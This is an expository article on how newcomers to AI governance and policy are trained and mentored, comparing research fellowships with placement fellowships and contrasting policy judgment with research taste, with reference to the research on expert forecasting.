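# Mentorship for AI governance and policy researchers

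## Who enters AI governance and who guides them

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the study of those things. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the first chapter of an Oxford handbook, uses the term both for the norms and institutions that shape AI and for the policy and research work meant to produce good outcomes from AI. An earlier research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), distinguishes the field, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with the technical questions of how to build it.

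People enter AI governance from many professions. Horizon, an organization that places technology experts in Washington policy jobs, has taken on engineers, data scientists, historians, lawyers and doctors. GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, has trained recent graduates alongside journalists and senior government officials. Newcomers are therefore not necessarily young. The barriers they face are often practical. Żurek (2026) points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many jobs require people to be based in Washington or Brussels, and that some public posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

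### Research and practice

Research in AI governance produces written work. Fellows on GovAI's research track may write a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Practice is the work of adopting and applying rules in a government or company, such as drafting a bill, briefing an official, or running an agency process from first proposal to final regulation.

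Wagstaff (2026), a scientist who previously worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described in a talk what a stint in the US Senate had involved. Wagstaff did technical analysis of bills on AI, NASA, commercial space and aviation, developed ideas for new legislation and looked for partners in both parties. The work also included meeting constituents, companies and federal agencies, and training colleagues to use AI in the office. Little of this work would appear in a list of publications.

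Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, drew an early distinction between "AI strategy research" and "AI policy implementation", and argued that most implementation had to wait because nobody yet knew which policies to ask for. Flynn later marked the post as no longer endorsed. Legislators went ahead, with California enacting safety and transparency rules for the developers of the most advanced AI in September 2025 and New York following within months.

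Research and policy work overlap, since the same think tank employee may write a paper and then brief congressional staff on it. But a researcher can usually choose the question and publish the answer under their own name. A staffer works on whatever the office needs that week, for a politician or official who makes the decision and puts their name on it.

### The offices where practice happens

Many programs for newcomers focus on Washington, and their descriptions assume familiarity with its institutions. Congress, the national legislature, has 435 representatives in the House and 100 senators. Each member has a personal office, whose staff work only for that member and cover many subjects. *The US AI policy landscape*, from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, repeats a common description of these offices as 535 small businesses, each with its own priorities and culture.

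Committee staff work for a group of members responsible for one area, such as commerce. Committees amend bills and decide whether to advance them or let them die, so 80,000 Hours considers committee jobs usually more influential than jobs in a member's personal office. Staffers in both kinds of job almost always work for one party, and they rarely switch parties later.

An executive agency carries out the laws that Congress passes. It writes the detailed rules, enforces them and spends the money. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Department of Commerce restricts which technologies American companies may sell abroad. Most agency employees are career civil servants who stay when the president changes. Political appointees fill the top posts and usually leave with the president who chose them.

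A think tank is a research organization that tries to influence policy without formal power to make it. Its influence depends on officials' trust and on timing. New administrations also recruit staff from think tanks that share their outlook.

People in all of these places write policy memos, which are short documents for a particular decision maker that set out a problem, the options and usually a recommendation. The reader may have ten minutes for the memo and have to decide the same day. Horizon teaches memo writing before its fellows start work, and 80,000 Hours counts drafting memos among the things that make a junior job worthwhile.

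### Four routes in

A research fellowship gives a newcomer a few months to carry out a project under a supervisor. GovAI's next London round runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027 and pays £12,000. Fellows spend the first two weeks settling on a project and the remaining ten carrying it out.

A placement fellowship trains people and then pays or arranges for them to work inside a government office or think tank. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a copy of Horizon's announcement for 2027, describes part-time remote training from January to March, a search for a host in April and May, and then a full-time post of six or twelve months, with a possible second term. Base salaries range from $78,000 for junior fellows to more than $190,000 for senior ones. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks.

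A pairing scheme brings together a technical researcher and a policy practitioner so that each can teach the other. The best-established example is the Royal Society's scheme in Britain, which covers all the sciences. The Royal Society's *New MPs, civil servants and scientists swap roles* (2026) reports that the scheme dates from 2001 and that 31 scientists were due to take part in March 2026. Each scientist spends a week in Westminster shadowing a parliamentarian or civil servant, who is then invited to the scientist's institution, according to the University of Bath's *Applications are open for the Royal Society Pairing Scheme*.

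Training for staff already in government focuses on the technology, since they already know the institution. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026) advertised a three-day program on the university's campus in August for staff from both chambers of Congress. Cohorts are small, with 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024).

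Horizon also runs the Career Accelerator, a part-year online program for people who need contacts or a few months of funding more than a placement. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists mid-career professionals who need to bridge a three- to twelve-month transition among the program's intended users.

### Who answers for what

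"Mentor" is a loose word in this field, and it covers at least four jobs.

The supervisor is the subject expert responsible for feedback on the content of a fellow's work. If an argument about export controls rests on a misreading of the law, the supervisor should catch it. GovAI draws supervisors from its own team and a wider network, so a fellow's supervisor may well work outside GovAI.

The research manager is a program employee who coaches fellows on goals, deadlines and careers. According to GovAI's 2026 job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, the manager meets weekly with each of 10 to 15 fellows per cohort, recruits supervisors and pairs them with fellows. GovAI prefers research experience for this London post but does not require it. The Washington post, described in GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, has the same division of labor with about 10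 fellows, and familiarity with American policy is a strong plus.

Other programs divide the work between research managers and supervisors differently. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a 2026 listing for a part-time post in London, has the research manager comment on drafts and methods for 8 to 14 fellows. At GovAI that is mainly the supervisor's task, so a fellow cannot tell from the job title alone whom to ask.

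In a placement fellowship, the fellow's main guide is a manager in the congressional office, agency or think tank where the fellow works. This manager assigns the tasks and judges the results. Horizon leaves supervision and direction entirely to the host office. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, pays its fellows in full and lets the office and the fellow agree on a portfolio of issues. Its *How to host a fellow* tells supervisors that they need not check in with the program during the fellowship. So the organization that selected and trained the fellow has little formal say in what the fellow learns on the job, and the manager who does have that say also has a legislative office to run. The American Political Science Association, which runs an older congressional fellowship, describes its program in its *Fellowship FAQs* as experiential learning, "not a research fellowship",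 in which fellows do much the same work as regular staff.

An informal career mentor, such as a former boss, an older colleague or an alumnus of the same program, explains which offices are worth joining and makes introductions, but has no formal responsibility for the person they advise. Programs cannot assign these relationships, but they try to make them more likely, for instance through Horizon's community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Such relationships can matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours describes junior think tank researchers who get their first political job by following a senior colleague into a new administration.

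### From a handful of researchers to hundreds of fellows

GovAI dates its founding to 2016, at Yale University. According to its 2018 annual report, by the end of that year it had five full-time researchers and was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. The report described the field as "in its infancy". Dafoe called scholarly attention to the subject "negligible" and warned that getting up to speed could take several months, even in such a new field. Flynn, who had been recruiting for the Oxford institute, wrote in 2017 that most interested people, including very talented ones, would find no way to contribute directly for now, partly because the existing organizations could not absorb them.

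Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, began making grants in AI governance around 2015. Muehlhauser (2021) reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that the foundation had struggled to spend as fast as it wanted, in part because so few people combined the right interests, skills and experience with sympathy for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Longtermism is common in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA has supplied AI safety with much of its money and staff.

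Formal routes into AI governance developed slowly. GovAI directed newcomers to a Governance of AI Fellowship in its 2019 annual report. But in May 2023, Stein-Perlman (2023) complained in *AI strategy career pipeline* that several summer research programs had lapsed that year. In the comments on the post, Ben Garfinkel of GovAI said that its summer fellowship accepted about 5 percent of applicants and that the organization was turning away people who seemed really promising.

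Three years later, GovAI reports nearly 20,000 applications a year and acceptance rates of 0.5 percent in London and 0.2 percent in Washington. It has room for more than 100 fellows a year, and the cohort sizes it gives for the two cities total 120 to 140. When Horizon published the job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* in January 2026, it had placed more than 80 people since 2022 and was preparing another 35, not all of them for work on AI.

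Żurek counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance and policy work, and guesses that the number who finish each year is in the mid-hundreds. The count covers only programs in the part of the AI safety community concerned with extreme risks, so it excludes general schemes such as APSA's. It is approximate because some programs take governance mentors only occasionally. Żurek expects far more people, 2,000 to 2,500, to graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026.

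The number of people already working in the field has also grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that non-technical AI safety, which includes governance, policy and advocacy, has about 500 full-time staff, up from about 100 in 2022. McAleese looked through team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organization. The list of organizations includes no congressional offices, so it misses many of the practitioners a placed fellow would learn from.

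The fellowships turn out about as many people each year as McAleese found working in the whole field in 2025, and most of the field's staff had at most a few years' experience in it. Even with a wide margin of error in this comparison, experienced mentors are likely to be in short supply.

### The evidence and its limits

Program documents, including application pages, job advertisements and instructions for host offices, are the most plentiful source. They are reliable on formal matters such as pay, length and who reports to whom. But they are written to attract applicants and hosts, and they describe the arrangement as its designers intend it. They don't establish whether the weekly meeting takes place or whether it helps.

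Programs also survey their own alumni. GovAI reports that around 90 percent of participants are very likely to recommend its fellowship. Such answers measure satisfaction, but without a comparison group they cannot show what participants would have achieved otherwise.

Independent information on what employers want is even scarcer. Żurek searched about three years of posts and documents on hiring in AI safety and was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. The fullest public account of what governance organizations look for dated from 2023, and much of the remaining material came from a few organizations that publish a lot.

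First-hand accounts such as Wagstaff's list describe the daily work most closely, but they are few, and because they are voluntary, they probably overrepresent people for whom things went well. Press investigations have focused more on who funds placed fellows than on what the fellows learn. Randomized experiments would best show whether a given kind of training works, but those that bear on policy judgment come largely from other fields, such as forecasting world events, and it is uncertain how well their results apply to a Senate office.

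## How policy judgment differs from research taste

Research taste is the ability to choose research questions and methods likely to yield important results. Policy judgment is the ability to decide which policy action to pursue, when, through whom and in what form, given the politics and institutions involved. Supervisors in research fellowships are well placed to teach research taste, but the offices that host fellows need policy judgment, which a good researcher can lack.

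Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defined research taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. Olah distinguished taste from technique, such as skill at training models. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah called taste probably the hardest skill to develop. Taste also guides smaller decisions within a project, such as which odd results to pursue.

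Writing on policy judgment is more scattered. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on five posts to list what governance jobs require. The list mixes factual knowledge and social skills with a feel for political timing and a willingness to accept partial wins.

### The parts of policy judgment

Policy judgment starts with knowing how an institution decides in practice. A committee formally votes on a bill, but the chair decides whether the vote happens, and a trusted staffer may decide whether the chair hears of the bill at all. The counterpart in research is hands-on familiarity with methods and materials, and Olah warns newcomers against trying to pick the perfect problem before they have started to gain it. A researcher's familiarity with a method stays useful for years and in any country, but knowledge of an office can be out of date after one election, and someone well qualified to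 work on British policy may be poorly qualified to work on American policy.

To judge a policy's net value, an adviser asks whether it would do more good than harm, after counting the cost of compliance, the chance of weak enforcement and whatever the policy displaces. This resembles a researcher's sense of which problems are important, but a researcher assesses a project they will carry out themselves, while the adviser has to assess the version of the policy likely to emerge after legislators, lobbyists and agency lawyers have changed it.

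Timing matters in both research and policy work. A researcher asks whether the tools for a problem exist yet and whether someone else will publish first. People can still find a paper that appeared two years too early, but a proposal that reaches an office in the wrong month may go unread, and the official who might have sponsored it may not come back to it.

Policy work also requires choosing who delivers an idea and in what form. The same idea can reach an official as a bill, an amendment, a letter from a hospital or a phone call from a former colleague. Researchers make comparable choices when they decide which finding to lead with, but readers are supposed to judge a paper without regard to who wrote it. Policymakers have too little time to judge ideas that way. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) lists trust in the messenger among the things effective advocates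 work to build.

Cairney also distinguishes uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, where people can understand the same problem in more than one way. More evidence reduces uncertainty, but it doesn't settle which understanding prevails. Tobacco control campaigners had strong evidence that smoking was harmful, but they also appealed to people's concern for children, estimated the economic costs, and set a right to clean air against the right to smoke. People could likewise treat a harmful failure of an AI system as a consumer protection issue or a national security issue, and the choice affects which committee takes it up.

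Accepting partial wins has a less exact counterpart in research. Researchers also settle for less than they hoped, and Olah counts excessive attachment to one direction among the common failures of taste. But researchers can choose which part to keep. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whom Olah quotes, favors projects that take most of the work and reach only a fraction of the goal, provided that they isolate the main obstacle. Legislative negotiators, by contrast, usually reach agreement by removing the contested part, so what passes is often the part that was easiest to agree on. The adviser must then judge whether the remainder is worth having, and whether it makes the rest easier or harder to get later.

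### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of political timing in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which examined the American federal government. He used the term "policy window" for a short period when a proposal can be adopted because attention, a workable solution and political support coincide.

Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, the problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have developed. The political stream contains conditions, such as the national mood, that affect which issues get attention. When a window opens, someone has to join the three by showing that a particular solution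 addresses the current problem. Kingdon called the people who invest time and resources in doing this policy entrepreneurs.

A change of government, a shift in the national mood or a new way of defining a problem can open a policy window, according to a summary of Kingdon in Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*. Some of these events are predictable. The window closes when the crisis passes, a key person leaves, the problem appears fixed or no single proposal stands out. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone uses them.

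Researchers expect to identify a problem and then look for a solution. In Kingdon's account, the solution has to exist already when a problem gets attention, because that attention fades within weeks or months, while a serious proposal can take years or decades to develop. During those years, other people criticize and modify the idea, and officials get used to hearing it. Cairney describes the result as solutions chasing problems. A newcomer who starts drafting a proposal when the crisis reaches the news is probably too late.

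Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, which they can prepare for but not create. Cairney adds that later studies of smaller countries and of local and regional governments found that individuals had more influence over events. A fellow in a state legislature may therefore have more control over timing than one in Congress.

Kingdon's framework is popular, but researchers often use it loosely. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or related chapters, only 334 of which said in their abstracts that they applied the framework. Critics complain that scholars define its terms differently. The framework is also easier to apply to a law that has passed than to a decision about next month. A newcomer can use it to decide what to watch, but must still judge whether a particular senator's sudden interest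 amounts to a window.

### Success, judges, repetition and error

A research project succeeds if its result is true and important enough for others to build on. A policy effort succeeds only if it changes what a government or company does and that change does some good. A bill can pass and make things worse. An adviser who measures success only by how many proposals are adopted will learn to favor whatever is easy to adopt.

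Researchers can succeed even when nearly everyone around them disagrees. Christian Szegedy, another researcher Olah quotes, recalled that most of the work that turned out well was work everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees some truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed tell fewer such stories. Still, researchers can eventually win over doubters with a good experiment. A bill, however, needs a majority to agree before anyone can see whether it works, so an adviser must treat other people's opinions, even mistaken ones, as part of the problem.

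It is also less clear who can judge the result. Officials, opponents and voters decide whether a proposal is adopted, but nobody may ever find out whether it did good or whose effort mattered. A grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argued that advocates have little idea which of their actions helped, and that they often disagree strongly with one another. The grantmaker was defending the decision to hire funders without advocacy experience and had entered grantmaking early, so had some reason to think experience overrated.

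Feedback on research taste is slow too. Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few real tests of their ideas each year, and suggests asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 as a quick substitute. The sharper difference is that a researcher can rerun an experiment with one thing changed, but nobody can rerun a hearing. By the time a similar bill comes up, the committee has new members and the old ones remember the first attempt.

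Finally, when a research project fails, the main loss is some months of the researcher's time. Sergey Gorbunov, also quoted by Olah, describes graduate school as a place to try and fail as often as necessary. Few congressional offices can offer that. If a junior staffer gives a senator a wrong figure, the senator may repeat it in public, and a badly drafted rule can burden thousands of people who had no part in the decision. A research supervisor can let a fellow spend two weeks on an idea that will probably fail, because the fellow will learn from it. A manager in a host office has to catch a mistake before it leaves the office, which is safer for everyone but gives the fellow less experience of being wrong.

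### Particular cases and general methods

In *Political judgement*, a talk for BBC radio, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1957) asked what it is to have good judgment in politics. In the text later printed in the New York Review of Books, Berlin (1996) answered that it is a grasp of one situation in all its particulars. In political action, Berlin wrote, "laws are far and few indeed: skills are everything." If a statesman in a crisis asks experts to collect similar cases from history and extract a law from them, they will find few cases. Once they have removed whatever is unique to each, the remainder will be too general to help, and the detail they removed may be the one that decides the matter.

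Berlin doubted that political judgment could literally be taught. Scientists don't need it for their work, and Berlin thought their training often made them worse at politics, because they expected methods that worked in their own field to work everywhere. This is a warning for technical researchers entering policy, though Berlin also called it obscurantism to deny that science has something to offer politics.

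Berlin's argument rests on famous statesmen, such as Bismarck and Franklin Roosevelt, whom he chose knowing that they had succeeded, and it provides no way to recognize good judgment before the results are known. *Isaiah Berlin and the aesthetics of judgment* describes a related circularity, in which people explain good judgment by good character and then find character just as hard to define. Hörcher (2026), in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, ties Berlin's position to the belief that people are free and that political cultures differ, so that statements about politics depend on close attention to circumstances. Berlin considered experience crucial, which leaves room for learning judgment through apprenticeship, even if lectures are of little use.

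Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard shared Berlin's concern with particulars but turned it into office routines in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) summarizes the main ones. Staff facing a new situation list what is known, unclear and presumed. When someone offers a historical comparison, they list the likenesses and differences, and May advised further discussion if they found fewer than three of either. They draw up a timeline of the issue and ask what new evidence would change a presumption. They also look at the experiences that shaped the people and organizations involved, to improve on their initial stereotypes.

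In one of the book's cases, the Carter administration treated a Soviet brigade in Cuba as a new provocation in 1979, and the ensuing row helped sink an arms control treaty in the Senate. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, the administration could have avoided the episode if any of the main participants had asked when the brigade arrived. It had been there since the early 1960s. A newcomer can learn to ask that question routinely. Similar questions are useful in AI policy, where advocates often propose a regulator modeled on those for aviation or nuclear power but seldom list how AI differs from those industries.

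The evidence for these routines consists of case studies. The main success is the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy's advisers handled more than twenty years before anyone wrote the routines down. Donato acknowledges that following them does not guarantee a good outcome.

Eugene Bardach went further in putting policy work into written steps. His *A practical guide for policy analysis* (2012), which distills more than 35 years of teaching, sets out eight: define the problem, assemble evidence, construct alternatives, select criteria, project outcomes, confront the trade-offs, decide, and tell the story. Its appendices cover how to understand public institutions and gather political support, the areas where Berlin would have expected instruction to help least. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) offers policymakers four strategies for getting proposals onto the agenda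 and adopted, to be chosen according to the problem, the policy and the political context.

An analyst can use the steps of a policy analysis as a checklist in any order, even if, as critics of stepwise analysis object, real policymaking rarely follows such a sequence. A checklist helps with weighing net value because people under pressure forget to consider alternatives. It helps less with timing and the choice of messenger. A newcomer can learn from a guide to find out whom the committee chair trusts, but the guide won't contain this year's answer. Newcomers can probably learn which questions to ask from a course, but they need experience or an experienced colleague to answer them.

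Research taste is no more codified than policy judgment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *Two rules for good research taste*, calls it deeply personal and describes it as a set of heuristics for judging which problems to tackle and which papers to read. Policy judgment therefore needs different treatment mainly because policy attempts can't be repeated and mistakes can do serious harm, and less because it is harder to explain.

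### What employers wanted in 2023

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still draws on Sam Clarke's 2023 post about hiring needs. Clarke held semi-structured interviews with a few people who were hiring at research organizations, think tanks and AI companies, and spoke to two others about technical work for governance.

All the organizations wanted people for policy development, meaning designing concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Demand was high because policy windows had begun to open more often. Supply was short partly because few people were skilled at both high-level strategy (weighing the net value of different policies) and tactical analysis of implementation (down to what a particular person in a particular agency would have to do).

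Some of the people Clarke spoke to also described where junior researchers fell short. They knew too few concrete facts about the legal powers of institutions, how AI systems are trained, relevant areas of law or past cases such as American cybersecurity regulation. They put too much effort into learning what each organization in the field was working on, although this is easy to pick up. Some wrote poorly or had trouble breaking a complex question into useful parts. For jobs in corporate or political settings, they also needed to come across as mature and professional. Clarke presented these points as anecdotal.

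The complaint about facts fits the emphasis that Berlin, Neustadt and May placed on particulars. Think tanks also valued people who could produce a decision memo quickly when a policy window opened. This seems to conflict with Kingdon's view that it is too late by then to start a proposal from scratch, but both can be true if the memo adapts an existing proposal. In that case, a newcomer needs a stock of worked-out ideas as well as the ability to write fast.

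Clarke's post is now mainly of historical interest. It describes what a few employers said they wanted but doesn't track which hires did well, and it predates most of the growth in fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats several of its conclusions in 2026, but this is only partly independent confirmation because its description of how to weigh a policy quotes Clarke. The newer support comes from unpublished data, which point to strong demand for experienced political operators, whom a fellowship of a few months cannot produce, and for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge. The 2026 review contains no newer evidence on the weaknesses of junior governance researchers.

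### One draft, two readers

In a hypothetical example, a fellow has written a two-page memo for a senator on the Commerce Committee, proposing that companies report AI incidents to the federal government. A research supervisor comments on the memo first, then a former legislative staffer does.

| Passage in the draft | Research supervisor | Former legislative staffer |
|---|---|---|
| "AI incidents are rising fast, and no law requires companies to report them." | Rising in which database? More press coverage would produce the same curve. The second half is wrong: the law California passed in 2025 has a reporting duty for the largest developers. | Open with one incident from our state. If California has a law, the first question will be whether this overrides it. Have an answer. |
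| "An incident is any event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm." | Two readers would classify the same case differently. Try the definition on twenty known cases. Keep near misses, since they are where most of the learning is. | This covers every shop with a chatbot, and they will all call us. Start with deaths, serious injuries and major security breaches. Drop near misses. |
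| "Congress should create an independent agency to receive the reports." | Compare this with other options. Pilots report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. Does that separation increase reporting? | A new agency means new money and another committee. Use the standards institute we already oversee, and write it as an amendment to a bill that has to pass. |
| "Further research is needed on penalties." | Good. Say what finding would settle the question. | Cut this. The senator needs a position on penalties, and a fallback. |
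| The author's name and think tank | Add a note on who funded the work. | Who else is asking for this? A letter from the state hospital association would do more than our memo. |

The supervisor checks whether the claims are true and the proposal would work as described, while the staffer checks whether the senator can use it and raises matters the text doesn't mention, such as who will call the office. The fellow can satisfy both readers on most points. For instance, correcting the claim about existing law also prepares the senator for the question about California.

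Policy judgment and research taste conflict over whether the bill should require reports of near misses. The staffer is probably right that dropping this requirement makes the bill easier to pass, and the supervisor may be right that a reporting system without near misses would teach regulators little. The fellow needs both kinds of knowledge to estimate how much the narrower reporting duty is worth and how likely Congress is to widen it later. One possible compromise is to make near-miss reports voluntary and confidential. If the amendment then fails, the fellow will not learn whether it would have passed with a different definition.

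## Experiments on training political judgment

A fellow whose amendment fails may learn little from it, because good proposals often fail for unrelated reasons. For example, the committee chair may retire, or the session may end without a vote because two party leaders disagree over a spending bill. Success is just as hard to interpret, since several groups may claim credit for the same bill.

Delay adds to the confusion. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. Someone who worked on the first bill could reasonably have called it a failure during that year and groundwork for the second bill afterward. Finding out whether the new law makes AI safer will take years more, and by then many of its drafters will have changed jobs.

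Even when an outcome is quick and clear, it is weak evidence of whether a single judgment was good. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who estimates a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck. To find out which, someone has to collect many judgments made at 70 percent and check whether about 70 percent of them came true. That is difficult in both national security and AI policy, because important events are rare and officials seldom put numbers on their expectations.

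### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposite experiences with expert judgment. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who made good decisions while usually considering only one plan. They imagined carrying it out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

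In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Poker is regular enough even though luck decides many hands, because a player can learn to recognize favorable bets. Stock picking mostly fails the first condition, because stock prices already reflect any public information that could have been used to predict them.

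Kahneman and Klein also warn that a correct intuition and a mistaken one feel the same, so a mentor's confidence is poor evidence that the mentor is right. Professionals can be expert at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" when feedback is accurate and reliable and "wicked" when it is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives Hogarth's example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. Kahneman and Klein repeat an example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing hands between patients, which infected them and confirmed the hunches.

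Something similar can happen in a legislature. A staffer is sure that a senator will never support a bill, so nobody calls the senator's office, and the senator votes no. Twenty years of such experience would strengthen the staffer's belief whether or not it was true.

### AI policy work, task by task

Because expertise varies from task to task, a mentor needs to apply the two conditions to each task separately. Nobody has measured how regular these tasks are, so the entries below are inferences from Kahneman and Klein's theory.

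| Task | Reliable cues? | Time until feedback | Practice in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a memo that its reader will use | Yes, since one reader's habits are fairly stable | Days | Dozens of memos |
| Predicting a bill's next step, such as a hearing | Some, from the calendar and the chair's priorities | Weeks or months | Dozens of predictions, for someone following many bills |
| Choosing who should present a proposal | Some, but they change with staff and elections | Weeks, with no view of how another messenger would have done | A handful of choices |
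| Recognizing a policy window | Few | Months | One or two windows |
| Predicting how companies will respond to a rule | Some, from older rules in other industries | A year or more | Rarely any |
| Judging whether a law does more good than harm | Few, for a new technology | Years, and people often dispute the answer | None |

Memo writing comes closest to a kind learning environment, but the feedback reflects how the reader received the memo. Senators may like a memo because it agrees with what they already think. A fellow who learns only from such reactions will get better at pleasing readers, so someone else has to judge whether the advice was sound.

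The conditions also suggest how far to trust a mentor. A former committee staffer is probably skilled at predicting what the chair will do next month, but has had almost no chance to learn to predict what an AI law will do over ten years. The staffer may sound equally sure about both.

### Two decades of expert forecasts

In a study that ran for almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts by comparing their forecasts with what happened. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the study covered 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and it collected 82,361 forecasts. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for instance that a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election.

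According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, yet barely did better than someone who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex to provide usable cues. But pundits' forecasts are rarely scored, so they may also have lacked feedback. A mentor can supply missing feedback, but practice cannot help if there are no usable cues to learn. Tetlock's study could not separate these two explanations for poor forecasting because it did not randomly assign anyone to training.

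### Scoring a forecast

Later experiments used the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

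The score, where lower is better, rewards fellows for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a fellow believes a hearing has a 70 percent chance of taking place. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5.

A good score requires calibration, meaning that events the forecaster gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. It also requires resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. If 5 percent of bills become law, a fellow who answers 5 percent for every bill is well calibrated, but those forecasts don't help in deciding which bill to work on.

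### The forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament among university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, built randomized experiments into its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which volunteers answered 199 forecasting questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

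The first year began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to about 45 minutes of training in probability, training in imagining alternative scenarios, or no training. The probability training taught people to start from comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of others' forecasts, or to work in an online team of up to 25.

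Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. In the middle weeks that a question was open, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.40 in the first year, compared with 0.36 for people with probability training and 0.30 for members of trained teams (lower is better). Mellers and colleagues used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so always answering 0.5 on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50 and the forecast of 0.7 above would score 0.18. Team members were also taught to give constructive criticism, so the measured benefit of teamwork includes the effect of that extra training.

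In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters into five elite teams, which averaged 0.19 in the same middle weeks. These forecasters did not slip back toward the average, as they would have been expected to if their first-year success had been luck. Mellers and colleagues (2015) found the same a year later in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters*. But the researchers chose the elite forecasters for their results, and those forecasters also updated their forecasts more often, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. The comparison therefore can't show how much anyone else would improve by joining such a group.

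The trained group beat the untrained group in each of the training experiment's four years, by 6 to 12 percent. The course never took more than an hour. Trained forecasters who explained a forecast by citing comparable cases tended to be more accurate, while those who cited the course's material on political actors and institutions did not.

The experiments provide less support for practice and feedback. All the forecasters in the training experiment could see their scores, so there was no comparison group without this feedback. People returning after a year in the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Forecasters who revisited the same question more often did better, but practice may not be the reason, because they chose how often to revisit it and later forecasts can draw on later news.

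A single result can be misleading. In September 2011, the researchers asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, in line with how often this had happened before, and gradually lowered their estimates. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, although the trained teams did better overall.

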